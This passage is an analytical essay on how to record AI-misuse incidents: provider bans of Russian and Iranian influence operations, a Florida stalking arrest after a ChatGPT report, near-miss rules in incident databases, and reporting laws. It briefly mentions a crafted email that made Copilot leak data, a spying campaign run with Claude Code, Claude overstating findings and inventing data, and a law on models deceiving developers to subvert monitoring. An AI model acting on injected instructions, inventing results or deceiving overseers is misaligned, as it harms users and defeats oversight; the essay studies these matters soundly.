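Terrorism researchers often use "disrupted" as another word for foiled. Dahl uses "disrupted" and "thwarted" interchangeably for plots, and the disruption is usually an arrest. In provider threat reports, the word usually means only that the company has closed accounts.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each of its 2026 cases, but in several of them the harm had already happened. One group of intruders took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published it on a website to extort a ransom. Another broke into a software company and extracted the data of roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic describes these thefts at length, so readers of the cases won't be misled, but anyone who only counts "operations disrupted" will group them with plots that the company caught before they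 reached a victim.

A ban also doesn't show whether the operation ended. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the institute's website stayed live after the ban and new posts continued to appear.

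Some operations also come back to the same company. OpenAI's October 2025 report has a chapter on "recidivist" activity by an influence operation it calls Stop News, which OpenAI had exposed a year before. Others move to another company's models. Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the deepfake detection company Resemble AI, told the trade publication IT Brew that bad actors switch models when companies ban them (*OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI*). Ahmed has an interest in saying so because he sells an alternative to relying on bans, but the Takaichi and Burke cases also suggest this.

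Nobody knows how often banned users move elsewhere, because the cases that come to light are mostly those of people who moved carelessly. Presumably some people give up, especially those who had only a vague idea and no organisation behind them. If a company bans a first-time swindler who never tries again, it has prevented harm, but this can't be proved. Reading "disrupted" as either "prevented" or "merely displaced" overstates what is known about such a case.

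The sensible default after a ban is therefore to code the case as disrupted and leave the final outcome unknown. The coder can change the code to foiled if later evidence, such as an arrest, shows that the plot ended. If the operators reappear, the coder can add that they resumed. The entry should also give the date of the last check, because "no further activity seen" is weak evidence a day after the ban and stronger evidence after a year.

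### Two operations that had already published

In its October 2026 report, OpenAI named the two influence operations Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Dark Clark as a Russian operation in Latin America built around a fake research organisation. It hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. With ChatGPT's help, the operators forged papers that they passed off as leaks and wrote scripts for audio clips, and some of this material turned up online. Some of the invented stories reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

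The people behind Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation, pitched articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of the announcement. The operators also generated social media comments in batches, but few people liked or answered them.

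OpenAI said that it had banned the accounts, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that the company had "shut down" the two operations, a much larger claim. A fake research organisation with paid staff can survive without ChatGPT, especially if it hardly needed the tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with it.

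START's variables fit these operations fairly well, with one adjustment to the definition of success. In a bombing, success means carrying out the planned act of violence, whatever the death toll, and here it means getting the false story published or circulated, whatever readers then believed. The Iranian articles were completed and successful in that sense, while the comments were completed but achieved little. The Russian operation was at least partly successful. Both operations were also disrupted, but the bans alone don't justify coding either as foiled, because the operators had already published material and OpenAI's bans could not stop them from publishing more.

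Incident records need a separate field for how far the claims spread. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 (lowest) to 6 by how widely their material spreads. Bot Mutiny reports that the Russian operation received a 5, the first that OpenAI had disrupted at that level. A database with only a "disrupted" value would not distinguish this operation from the Takaichi campaign, which had 108 views.

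Ratings of this kind depend heavily on what the operators say about themselves, and people tend to exaggerate their achievements when reporting to their bosses. The claim that one false story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament came from the operations' internal reports, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI had a similar problem in 2024, when it rated Stop News a 3 largely because the operation appeared to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI (2025) reported that later research had shown the partnerships to be likely fictional. The Russian rating has firmer support, since fact-checkers and officials who deny a story have seen it. Still, the Stop News case is a good reason to keep old ratings alongside new ones and to note the evidence for each.

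### The Florida arrest

In 2026 a report from an AI company led to an arrest, which is still uncommon. The fullest account is IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of USA Today's reporting. In March a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up. He soon began writing about raping and killing his former girlfriend, and described the places she often went. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office. A deputy who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

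The police visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages the man had sent from several phone numbers. They arrested him that month. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and he pleaded guilty to all three on 13 August. Under the plea agreement, he received eight years' probation, with no prison term and no conviction entered. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he also received two years of electronic monitoring.

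The press described the case in different ways. Colton (2026) called it stalking in the headline *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, while the Ukrainian site Internetua reported in *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026) that ChatGPT had helped the FBI thwart a murder plan. Both descriptions are defensible because there are two efforts to code. The man had been harassing the woman for some time, so the stalking had been launched and had partly succeeded before the police stopped it. The killing was at most a plot. If it counts, the police foiled it before launch, with OpenAI's report and probably the woman's screenshots contributing.

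The police file contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so it does not show whether the system refused him. A coder should mark the refusal field as unknown.

Cases that end in an arrest after a provider's report will mostly concern violence. 박 (2026) explains in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that OpenAI may go to the police when its reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. A romance scam would not normally meet that standard. A count of these arrests would therefore be a poor measure of fraud or propaganda, where the company's usual response is a ban.

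### Would it have happened?

The hardest thing to code about the Florida case is whether the man would have killed the woman he was pursuing. He had named her as his victim and knew her habits. According to 박, he also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. He had written that he would kill her before the end of the month, and Asia Business Daily places his threats in March. If that is right, his deadline had passed weeks before the arrest in May. That might mean he was never going to do it, or that he was still working up to it. The arrest is easy to defend either way, since the police had good reason to act and he had committed other crimes. But "murder prevented" would be the wrong entry, because the evidence cannot establish that he would have killed her.

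The word "foiled" is part of the difficulty. START's definition requires that the plot was unsuccessful because of an intervention, which implies that it might have gone further without one. START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* mentions a test of how reliably the scheme could be applied. Such tests are useful, but two coders can agree about what would have happened and both be wrong.

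Dahl's discussion of the Lackawanna Six shows how weak the implied claim can be. The six men, Yemeni-Americans from near Buffalo, New York, had attended an al-Qaida training camp in 2001. The FBI arrested them in 2002, and President Bush cited the case as a broken al-Qaida cell. Dahl includes it among his examples of foiled plots and stresses the men's weapons training and links to senior al-Qaida figures, but he also says they were not actively plotting any attack when they were arrested. Without a plan, the arrests could not have prevented any particular attack, whatever the men might have done years later.

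In a sting, the perpetrator leaves little doubt that he was willing to carry out an attack, but he might not have found a weapon without the officers who gave him one. START notes the criticism that such operations may amount to entrapment. A provider could create a similar uncertainty by letting a user it suspects continue so that it can watch him. His later requests would be good evidence of what he intended but poor evidence of what he could have done alone.

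At the other extreme, some counterfactuals are almost certain. In the invented case of the retired teacher, the scammer had nothing left to do when the clerk blocked the payment, so a coder can say with confidence that the teacher would otherwise have lost the money. This conclusion covers only that payment and that victim, since the scammer may go on to target someone else.

The best general guide, as with refused requests, is how much the perpetrator still had to do, followed by whether he had the means and whether he had kept going after earlier setbacks. In START's American data, 13 plots ended when the plotters had only communicated their intent, and nobody knows how many of those would have become attacks. "Cannot judge" should be a common entry for early plots. "Likely" should be reserved for cases where the perpetrator had launched the attempt, or had the means in hand and a definite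 time and target, and the coder should record which applied. After a provider's ban there is sometimes better evidence, because the operators can be seen carrying on without the account, as the Takaichi campaign did without ChatGPT's help.

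## Near misses and hazards in AI incident databases

Editors of AI incident databases ask how close an event came to causing harm. They seldom have to guess what a plotter would have done next, and many of the events they handle involve no plotter.

A near miss is an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database's term for this is "near harm". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which nobody intended. A foiled plot requires someone who meant to cause harm and someone else who stopped them, but the harm may still have been months away. The 2006 airliner plot was foiled but was hardly a near miss, because nobody had boarded a plane with a bomb. An event can be both a foiled plot and a near miss, as when a bank clerk blocks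 a retired teacher's payment to a man posing as her grandson.

A hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm. The AIID's nearest equivalent is the issue, which its editors define as an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category because reports that described a risk but no event had piled up in the review queue. One report concerned a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships without naming a case, and a third described an experiment in which small changes to street signs fooled image-recognition software.

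The table applies the AIID's rules and the OECD's definitions to five events.

| Event | Foiled plot? | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car runs a red light and hits nobody | No | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| Researchers fool a car's software with an altered sign | No | Issue | Hazard |
| A chatbot refuses to write the fraudster's script, and he gives up | Yes, if he had a real plan | Normally nothing | Hazard, if the press reports it |
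| A bank clerk blocks the teacher's payment | Yes | Incident (near harm) | Hazard, or incident if her distress counts as harm |
| The teacher pays | No | Incident | Incident |

### The external-factor rule

In their October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor set two conditions for a near harm. The AI system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and an external factor independent of the system must have prevented that harm. A built-in safeguard that works as designed normally does not qualify.

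Two robot examples illustrate the rule. It is a near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee interrupts is also a near harm, provided that sources document both the chain of events and the intervention. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error.

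The two robots may have come equally close to hurting someone, but they differ in what stopped the harm. The AIID's "near harm" is therefore narrower than the everyday idea of a close call.

The OECD's experts once used a similar test. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (2023) reports that they described a near miss as an event in which harm "was avoided as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures". That wording could exclude the bank clerk, because banks train staff to spot customers who are being defrauded, and a clerk who follows that training is a safety measure. The AIID's editors consider only whether the safeguard was part of the AI system, which the clerk was not.

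Read literally, the rule excludes a case where a chatbot's malicious code doesn't run, because no outsider intervened and no safeguard worked. It probably also excludes a phishing email too clumsy to fool anybody, because the email could not readily have caused harm. The AIID will therefore tend to contain more attempts that outsiders foiled than attempts that failed by themselves.

### Refusals and bans

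A refusal is a safeguard working as designed, so under this rule a refused request does not count as an incident, however serious the plan. This holds even when the request amounts to an attempt, such as telling an AI agent to phone the teacher.

Bans by AI companies are harder to classify. Suppose the voice-cloning company stops the fraud before the bank has to. If its software recognises the recording as an impersonation and deletes it, a built-in safeguard has worked and there is nothing to record. If an investigator at the company reads the man's history and closes his account, the rule can be read two ways. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows, so a team that looks for abusers seems to be part of the system, and the ban would be another built-in safeguard. But the worker who cuts power to the robot probably works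 for the company that runs it, and his intervention counts. The robot example seems the better guide, because in both cases a person, not the machine, made the decision.

The other condition, that a chain of events could readily have produced harm, will decide most cases anyway. Investigators often find a user who has a script but has not yet called anybody, and a script alone does not meet that condition. The ban must also have prevented the harm, and a ban alone seldom shows that it did. For the case to qualify, the company would have to report, for example, that the man's agent had the teacher on the line, she was about to pay, and an investigator cut the connection.

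Many bans come after the harm. The AIID has a separate category, incident response, for concrete actions taken because of an incident. The bans that OpenAI announced in October 2026 belong there because the Russian and Iranian operators had already published their material, so a search for near harms would not find these bans.

The database does not record published totals of banned accounts as incidents, but it can record a study as an issue if the study reports a pattern without individual cases.

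### The case for the rule, and its cost

The AIID's editors collect harms so that other people can avoid repeating them, and a successful refusal leaves little to correct. Refusals would also overwhelm the database. Atherton and McGregor warn against setting the threshold so low that every software defect becomes an incident, and refusals must vastly outnumber the defects that reach the press. Refusals are also hard to verify. Counting them would be unfair too, because the developer with the strictest system would have the most incidents, and a careless reader would think that developer was the most dangerous.

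The AIID contains almost no evidence about safeguards that work. A researcher can find voice-cloning frauds that succeeded and a few that a clerk caught, but not attempts that a voice-cloning tool blocked. The researcher therefore cannot calculate the share of attempts that the tools block.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers an indirect way to look for the effect of safeguards, by estimating trends in harm and exposure separately. When exposure grows while harm per unit of exposure falls, the paper labels the trajectory "mitigating" and treats it as a sign that existing safeguards are working. That is reasonable for accidents, where nobody is trying to cause the harm, but a drop in the number of people attempting misuse would give the same result.

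The rule also makes the record depend on who owns the safeguard. If the bank's fraud software, rather than the clerk, blocks the payment, a safeguard has worked as designed, but the case probably still counts because the software is independent of the voice-cloning tool. If the tool itself had blocked the recording, the case would not be counted. It is even less clear what counts when one company runs both the chatbot that writes a phishing email and the mail service whose filter catches it.

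The rule is defensible for a database of harms, but counting foiled misuse requires a different source that covers what AI systems and their makers stopped. Regular totals from the companies would be more useful than individual records, because a single refusal is weak evidence that someone planned misuse.

### The OECD's hazards

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, classify events by whether harm occurred. In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition includes intentional misuse. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to the same kinds of harm. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a death, for example, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

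The OECD classes near misses as hazards. Its experts began with a four-step scale of hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident, but dropped the near-miss category because they could not determine objectively when a hazard had come close enough to an incident. The difficulty is real, but the resulting hazard category covers very different things. A fraud that a clerk stops seconds before the payment gets the same label as a report that voice-cloning tools are getting better.

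Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, instead count near misses as incidents, together with events that caused harm, and keep hazards separate. The AIID does much the same. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they planned to harmonise the AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards, but the two categories cannot match exactly while the OECD counts near misses as hazards and the AIID counts them as incidents. Anyone who compares only the incidents in the two databases will therefore count blocked frauds in the AIID and mostly miss them in the OECD monitor.

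Press coverage can also change the label in the monitor. Language models first classify the event from a summary, then classify each news article about it, and the event takes the most common label among the articles. In the OECD's example, an incident has three articles, the models classify two of them as hazards, and the event becomes a hazard. The label of a foiled fraud may therefore depend on whether most reporters wrote about the victim's ordeal or about the money she did not lose.

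The OECD's reporting form has the same gap. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The severity field runs from hazard to disaster, with no value for a near miss. Another mandatory field covers how the AI system relates to the incident. One of its options is "overreliance and intentional misuse", so a submitter could tick the same box for a lawyer who trusted a chatbot's invented citations and for a fraudster. The form also has an optional box for wrongful use and an optional field for action taken, which includes prevention. A careful submitter could describe the blocked payment by combining a hazard, wrongful use and prevention. If the submitter skips the optional fields, the record will not distinguish the fraud from a faulty product.

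### Near misses in other classification schemes

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) devised an older classification scheme, hosted by the AI Incident Database (AIID), that had a field for near misses. Two annotators classified each incident. On the database's *CSETv0* page, the field "Harm nearly missed?" shows 41 incidents in which harm occurred, 15 near misses and 44 unclear cases. The annotators could not say whether harm had occurred in nearly half of these 100 incidents, so such a field may not give clean counts.

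The scheme was also built mainly around accidents. Its intent field has 72 accidents, 24 unclear cases and only four that were deliberate or expected. The severity scale combines harm that happened with harm that almost did, so an event in which many people nearly died would be "critical", just like one in which they died. A reader who filters for severe cases also needs the near-miss field to tell which harms actually occurred. CSET later made this distinction more central in *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023), which separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, so that researchers can track the first while keeping a record of the second.

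Computer security defines near misses more broadly. VERIS, a vocabulary that security teams use to describe incidents, classifies events as confirmed security incidents, suspected incidents, false positives or near misses. In a near miss, the attacker's actions did not compromise anything. An intrusion stopped by a company's own defences can therefore be a near miss, whereas the AIID's rule would exclude a comparable attempt stopped by an AI system's safeguard. Of all these schemes, VERIS comes closest to what a count of foiled misuse needs, because it assumes a hostile actor and its definition of a near miss does not depend on who owned the defence.

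*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, instead uses a yes/no field for realized harm, marked yes only if a real party suffered a consequence. Another field records how each event came to light. Together, the two fields divide the 487 records as follows.

| How the event came to light | Records | Realized harm | No realized harm |
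|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 18 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 | 197 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 | 83 |

Of the 303 records without realized harm, 280 come from researchers and others who disclosed or demonstrated a weakness. Only 18 concern attacks or attempts in the wild. Counting every unrealized record as foiled would give a total about seventeen times too high, even if outsiders had foiled all 18. Kumar and colleagues keep the fields separate for a related reason. In 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, and the registry lists this as a demonstrated capability because no source documented harm to a customer.

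The registry has little information about what stopped the unrealized attacks. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how the security controls performed, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that work. The registry also excludes deepfakes, so the fraud against the teacher would not appear in it whether or not she paid.

### What near-miss reporting does in aviation and medicine

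Aviation safety experts use near misses to find out what might cause the next crash. In aviation, "incident" can mean a near miss, whereas AI databases use the word for harm. Under European and American aviation rules, an accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage, and an incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect safety. Under the European rules, a "serious incident" is one where the circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident.

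The best-known reporting scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Pilots, controllers and others send it accounts of errors and close calls. NASA runs it, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so the people who read the reports cannot punish those who send them. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and with some exceptions the FAA may not use the reports to take action against anyone. Wei and Heim write that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed information unavailable from other sources.

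Other industries also report near misses because they are much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents resulted in no harm and less than 1 per cent in major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events, presumably because both often have the same causes. For example, a nurse who almost gives the wrong drug because two labels look alike has found a fault that could later kill a patient.

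These systems are meant for learning and give poor counts. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that its reports cannot show how often events occur or give a stable trend. The model is also not easy to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

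### Honest error and deliberate misuse

Near-miss reporting relies on people being willing to describe their own mistakes. A pilot who misread an instrument wants to avoid a repeat, and since no harm was done, people broadly agree that he should not be punished for reporting himself. A fraudster, by contrast, does not want to prevent further fraud. Federal aviation rules make the same distinction by excluding criminal offences from the protection they give reporters. An amnesty for someone who cloned a grandson's voice to commit fraud would teach little that helps prevent it.

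Ratios of near misses to accidents from other fields do not carry over to AI fraud. Pilots do not choose which near misses become crashes, so a fall in near misses is fairly good news. A fraudster learns from the calls that banks block and changes his story or his target, so fewer near misses might mean that he has given up or that he has got better at avoiding bank clerks. Multiplying recorded AI frauds by 300, a ratio taken from medicine, would give only a guess at the number blocked.

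But other people make mistakes in a misuse case, and near-miss reporting suits them quite well. The voice-cloning company's checks let a recording through. The bank may have caught the payment only because one clerk had attended a training course the week before. Neither meant any harm, and each knows something that would help other companies. They have the same reasons to keep quiet as a pilot without protection, including embarrassment, lawsuits and regulators. A scheme that offered them confidentiality could collect near misses that would never reach a newspaper or the AIID.

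Sharing reports of near misses is harder in AI than in aviation. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete with one another and have been reluctant to share details of their models, and that incidents are spread over many industries. They add that publishing information about security weaknesses, and perhaps about misuse, carries risks that publishing information about ordinary safety hazards does not. Airlines can send every pilot a detailed account of a misleading instrument, but a similar account of how a fraud nearly worked would also help the next fraudster. The reports might therefore have to stay among the companies and the agency that receives them, with only totals and general lessons made public.

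### Which unrealized events the law covers

Statutory duties to report AI incidents deal almost entirely with harm that has happened. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act would also have covered near misses, because it defined a serious incident as one that led, or "might have led or might lead", to death, serious damage or major disruption of infrastructure. The enacted definition, in Article 3, covers only incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to the listed harms. The harm must have occurred, but a provider may have to report it before it is certain that its system was the cause, because a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough.

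The European list of harms includes breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, which need not involve injury or loss. An unsuccessful plot might still involve such a breach, for instance if the perpetrator misused somebody's personal data. But the reporting duties are limited. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Articles 73 and 55 cover high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the reports go to different authorities, none of which has a duty to combine or publish them.

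California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most powerful models, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth requires no harm, but it covers only the model's conduct. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If police arrested a user who was close to making a biological weapon with a model's help, the case would not meet the definition, because no harm had resulted.

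New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues describe it and the Californian law as limited to a handful of developers and to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, with no requirement to make reports public. A security breach can be serious before anyone is hurt, so that part of the New York law may cover some events in which no one was harmed. Neither law covers ordinary fraud or propaganda, whether or not it succeeds.

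As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. But Wei and Heim list China, where a 2023 regulation requires companies that offer generative AI services to report illegal content to the government. That duty depends on the content and not on whether there was a plot, so it could apply to a text or an image that never harmed anyone.

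The usual argument for leaving near misses out of mandatory schemes is that compulsion makes people secretive. Participants in the OECD's workshops thought that mandatory reporting could discourage companies from reporting on themselves, and in most industries near-miss reporting is voluntary. CSET has proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting for AI. But a parallel from data protection suggests that exempting events without harm has its own risk. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach notification rules, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a finding that states which closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

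For now, a company that discovers a plot before it harms anyone can largely decide for itself whether to report it. None of these three laws would have required OpenAI to tell the FBI about the man in Florida, and OpenAI did so under its own policy.

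## Whether a stopped plot was serious and whether AI mattered

Nobody doubts that there was a plot when a bomb kills people, but when the police arrest a man who has only talked about a bomb, the public learns of the danger mostly from the police, who have reason to present him as dangerous. An AI company that bans a user for planning a crime is in much the same position. Anyone who records such a case has to judge whether the plot was real and, if a chatbot featured in it, whether the chatbot made any difference.

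### Plots that informants helped to build

Since the FBI began to rely heavily on stings after September 2001, Americans have argued over whether foiled plots were real. In a sting, an informant or undercover agent pretends to share a suspect's aims, helps him plan, and often hands him a fake weapon. Agents arrest him when he tries to use it. Critics say the FBI has created plots this way and then taken credit for stopping them.

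The best-known numbers behind this criticism come from *The Informants*, Trevor Aaronson's 2011 investigation for the magazine Mother Jones, which covered 508 defendants in terrorism-related prosecutions since the attacks of 2001. Informants played a part in nearly half of the cases. Stings accounted for 158 defendants, or 31 per cent, and 49 of those had joined plots led by an FBI operative. *Illusion of Justice* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, reported similar figures. Informants were behind nearly half of more than 500 convictions and took an active part in the underlying plot in almost 30 per cent. The two counts cover many of the same prosecutions, so the second does little to confirm the first.

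Operatives probably led a larger share of the actual plots than 49 out of 508, because many of the 508 defendants faced charges such as fraud or lying to investigators in cases that involved no planned attack. By Aaronson's count, all but three of the decade's high-profile domestic plots were stings, and those are the cases that end up in datasets of foiled attacks.

An informant's presence proves little by itself, since some informants only listen and create no part of the plot. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015), Jesse Norris and Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk therefore coded prosecutions for twenty signs of possible entrapment, which they found to be widespread. Such signs do not establish entrapment, so the study could estimate only how often the question arises.

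The Newburgh case shows why critics find the pattern disturbing. In 2009 the FBI arrested four men from Newburgh, New York, who had tried to bomb synagogues with devices the FBI had made harmless. An informant had supplied the plan and offered the main defendant, James Cromitie, up to $250,000. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, said that "only the government could have made a terrorist out of Mr. Cromitie". She still let the convictions stand and sentenced the men to 25 years, but ordered their early release in 2023 and 2024.

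The judge could do both because entrapment law covers a narrower question than a dataset does. If the defence shows that the government induced the crime, federal prosecutors must prove that the defendant was already disposed to commit it. A jury can find that he was, and convict him, even if he would never have found a bomb or a target by himself. A conviction therefore establishes that the defendant was willing, but not that there would have been a plot without the FBI.

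Juries in a single case can disagree. In 2020, federal prosecutors charged six men with conspiring to kidnap Michigan governor Gretchen Whitmer. Two pleaded guilty. In April 2022 a jury acquitted two others, whose lawyers had argued that FBI informants drove the scheme, and could not agree on the remaining two. A second jury convicted those two in August. Someone coding the incident from its verdicts would record a real conspiracy, but also that a jury had acquitted two of the alleged members.

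Defenders of stings reply that agents offer suspects a way out. In 2010 the FBI arrested Mohamed Mohamud, a 19-year-old who had tried to set off what he thought was a car bomb at a Christmas tree ceremony in Portland, Oregon. According to the FBI's affidavit, undercover agents had told him children would be there and reminded him that he could choose otherwise. He went ahead, and a jury rejected his entrapment defence. Eric Holder, then the attorney general, said that people who called such operations entrapment had their facts wrong or did not fully understand the law.

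They also ask what the FBI should do instead, since if an agent leaves alone a man who wants to kill strangers, the man's next contact may have a real bomb. No informant was watching Faisal Shahzad, who had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, when he parked a car bomb in Times Square in May 2010. The bomb failed because he had built it badly.

That is a good argument for running stings, but a weaker one for counting every sting as a foiled attack. Mohamud's refusal of the way out is evidence that he was willing. The evidence for Cromitie's willingness is weaker because he was offered $250,000, and money can create willingness as well as reveal it. A count that includes both men alongside Najibullah Zazi, who had trained with al-Qaida in Pakistan and was preparing to bomb the New York subway in 2009, would record three plots, although only Zazi's had its own bomb-maker.

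### The NSA's 54 and the New York police's 14

Official totals are a further complication because agencies often publish them while defending their powers. In June 2013, weeks after Edward Snowden revealed the surveillance programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA), its director, Keith Alexander, said the programmes had contributed in 54 cases. He said 42 of these involved disrupted plots and 12 involved material support for terrorism, such as sending money. Thirteen of the 54 had a connection to the United States, 25 to Europe, 11 to Asia and five to Africa.

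Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, then made a stronger claim, telling colleagues that the programmes had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times. At a hearing in October, Senator Patrick Leahy said that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had some link to the United States, and Alexander agreed.

The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records caused the most controversy. Alexander's deputy, John Inglis, told senators that one of the 13 American cases came close to a "but for" example, meaning a case that would have gone differently without the records. It involved Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. In 2020 a federal appeals court found that the collection had been unlawful. The judges added that the classified record, which they had read, did not match the impression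 officials had given of how much the programme mattered in his case.

Two reviews published in January 2014 had already reached similar conclusions. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the telephone programme had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. New America, a Washington think tank, studied 225 people charged in the United States with jihadist terrorism offences. Telephone records had started the investigation in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and informants, tips and targeted intelligence had started most of them. The oversight board later took a more favourable view of a separate programme that targets foreigners abroad. The number 54 combined both programmes, so readers could not tell from it that one had been useful and the other had not.

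The New York Police Department had similarly claimed that 14 plots against its city had failed since 2001. The news organisation ProPublica went through the list in 2012 and found two or perhaps three clear-cut terrorist plots. One was Shahzad's, which the police had not stopped. Informants had played a significant or dominant part in three of the other 11, and officials themselves had questioned whether four more were credible or serious. In the last four, people had dropped the idea or never gone beyond talking about it.

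Britain's security service, MI5, tends to give a narrower total. Its director general said in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage plots since March 2017. The "late-stage" qualifier helps by excluding people who only talked, but outsiders still have to trust the agency's judgment of what counts as late. A list of cases would make all these totals easier to assess. ProPublica could check the New York claim because the police named the plots.

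### What AI companies gain from a dangerous user

An AI company that publishes an account of misuse benefits if the user sounds dangerous, because this makes its model look powerful and its investigators look alert. An agency defending its budget also benefits if a plot sounds frightening.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, that a few of the intrusions had succeeded, and that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The report quickly drew suspicion. Security researchers complained that it lacked the technical traces other defenders would need to find the same intruders or check the story. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, one of Anthropic's competitors, wrote on social media that companies were scaring people with dubious studies to get open models regulated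 out of existence. LeCun had interests of his own, since Meta had released many such models.

In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, the research and advisory firm Forrester defends AI companies' threat reports while acknowledging their commercial motive: "It is marketing, and we can't forget that." Forrester says that lack of trust holds back business customers, and that the reports reassure them that the company detected the abuse, stopped it and prevented a repeat. But it also argues that only the AI companies can see how attackers use their models, that ordinary security vendors usually reveal breaches only when forced to, and that security teams who dismiss the reports as hype will miss useful warnings.

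Some details make the companies' accounts easier to believe. Anthropic acknowledged in its November report that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented data during the intrusions, which made the attack look less impressive. This admission is more credible than a claim of vigilance because it goes against the company's interest. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, since each published case shows that a criminal got something out of their product, and they may therefore understate how much the criminal gained.

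The best protection is a fact that someone else can check. OpenAI's investigators could match the user's report on the Takaichi campaign with memes and hashtags that anyone could find online. They could not have done this for a plot that never went beyond the chat.

### The but-for test

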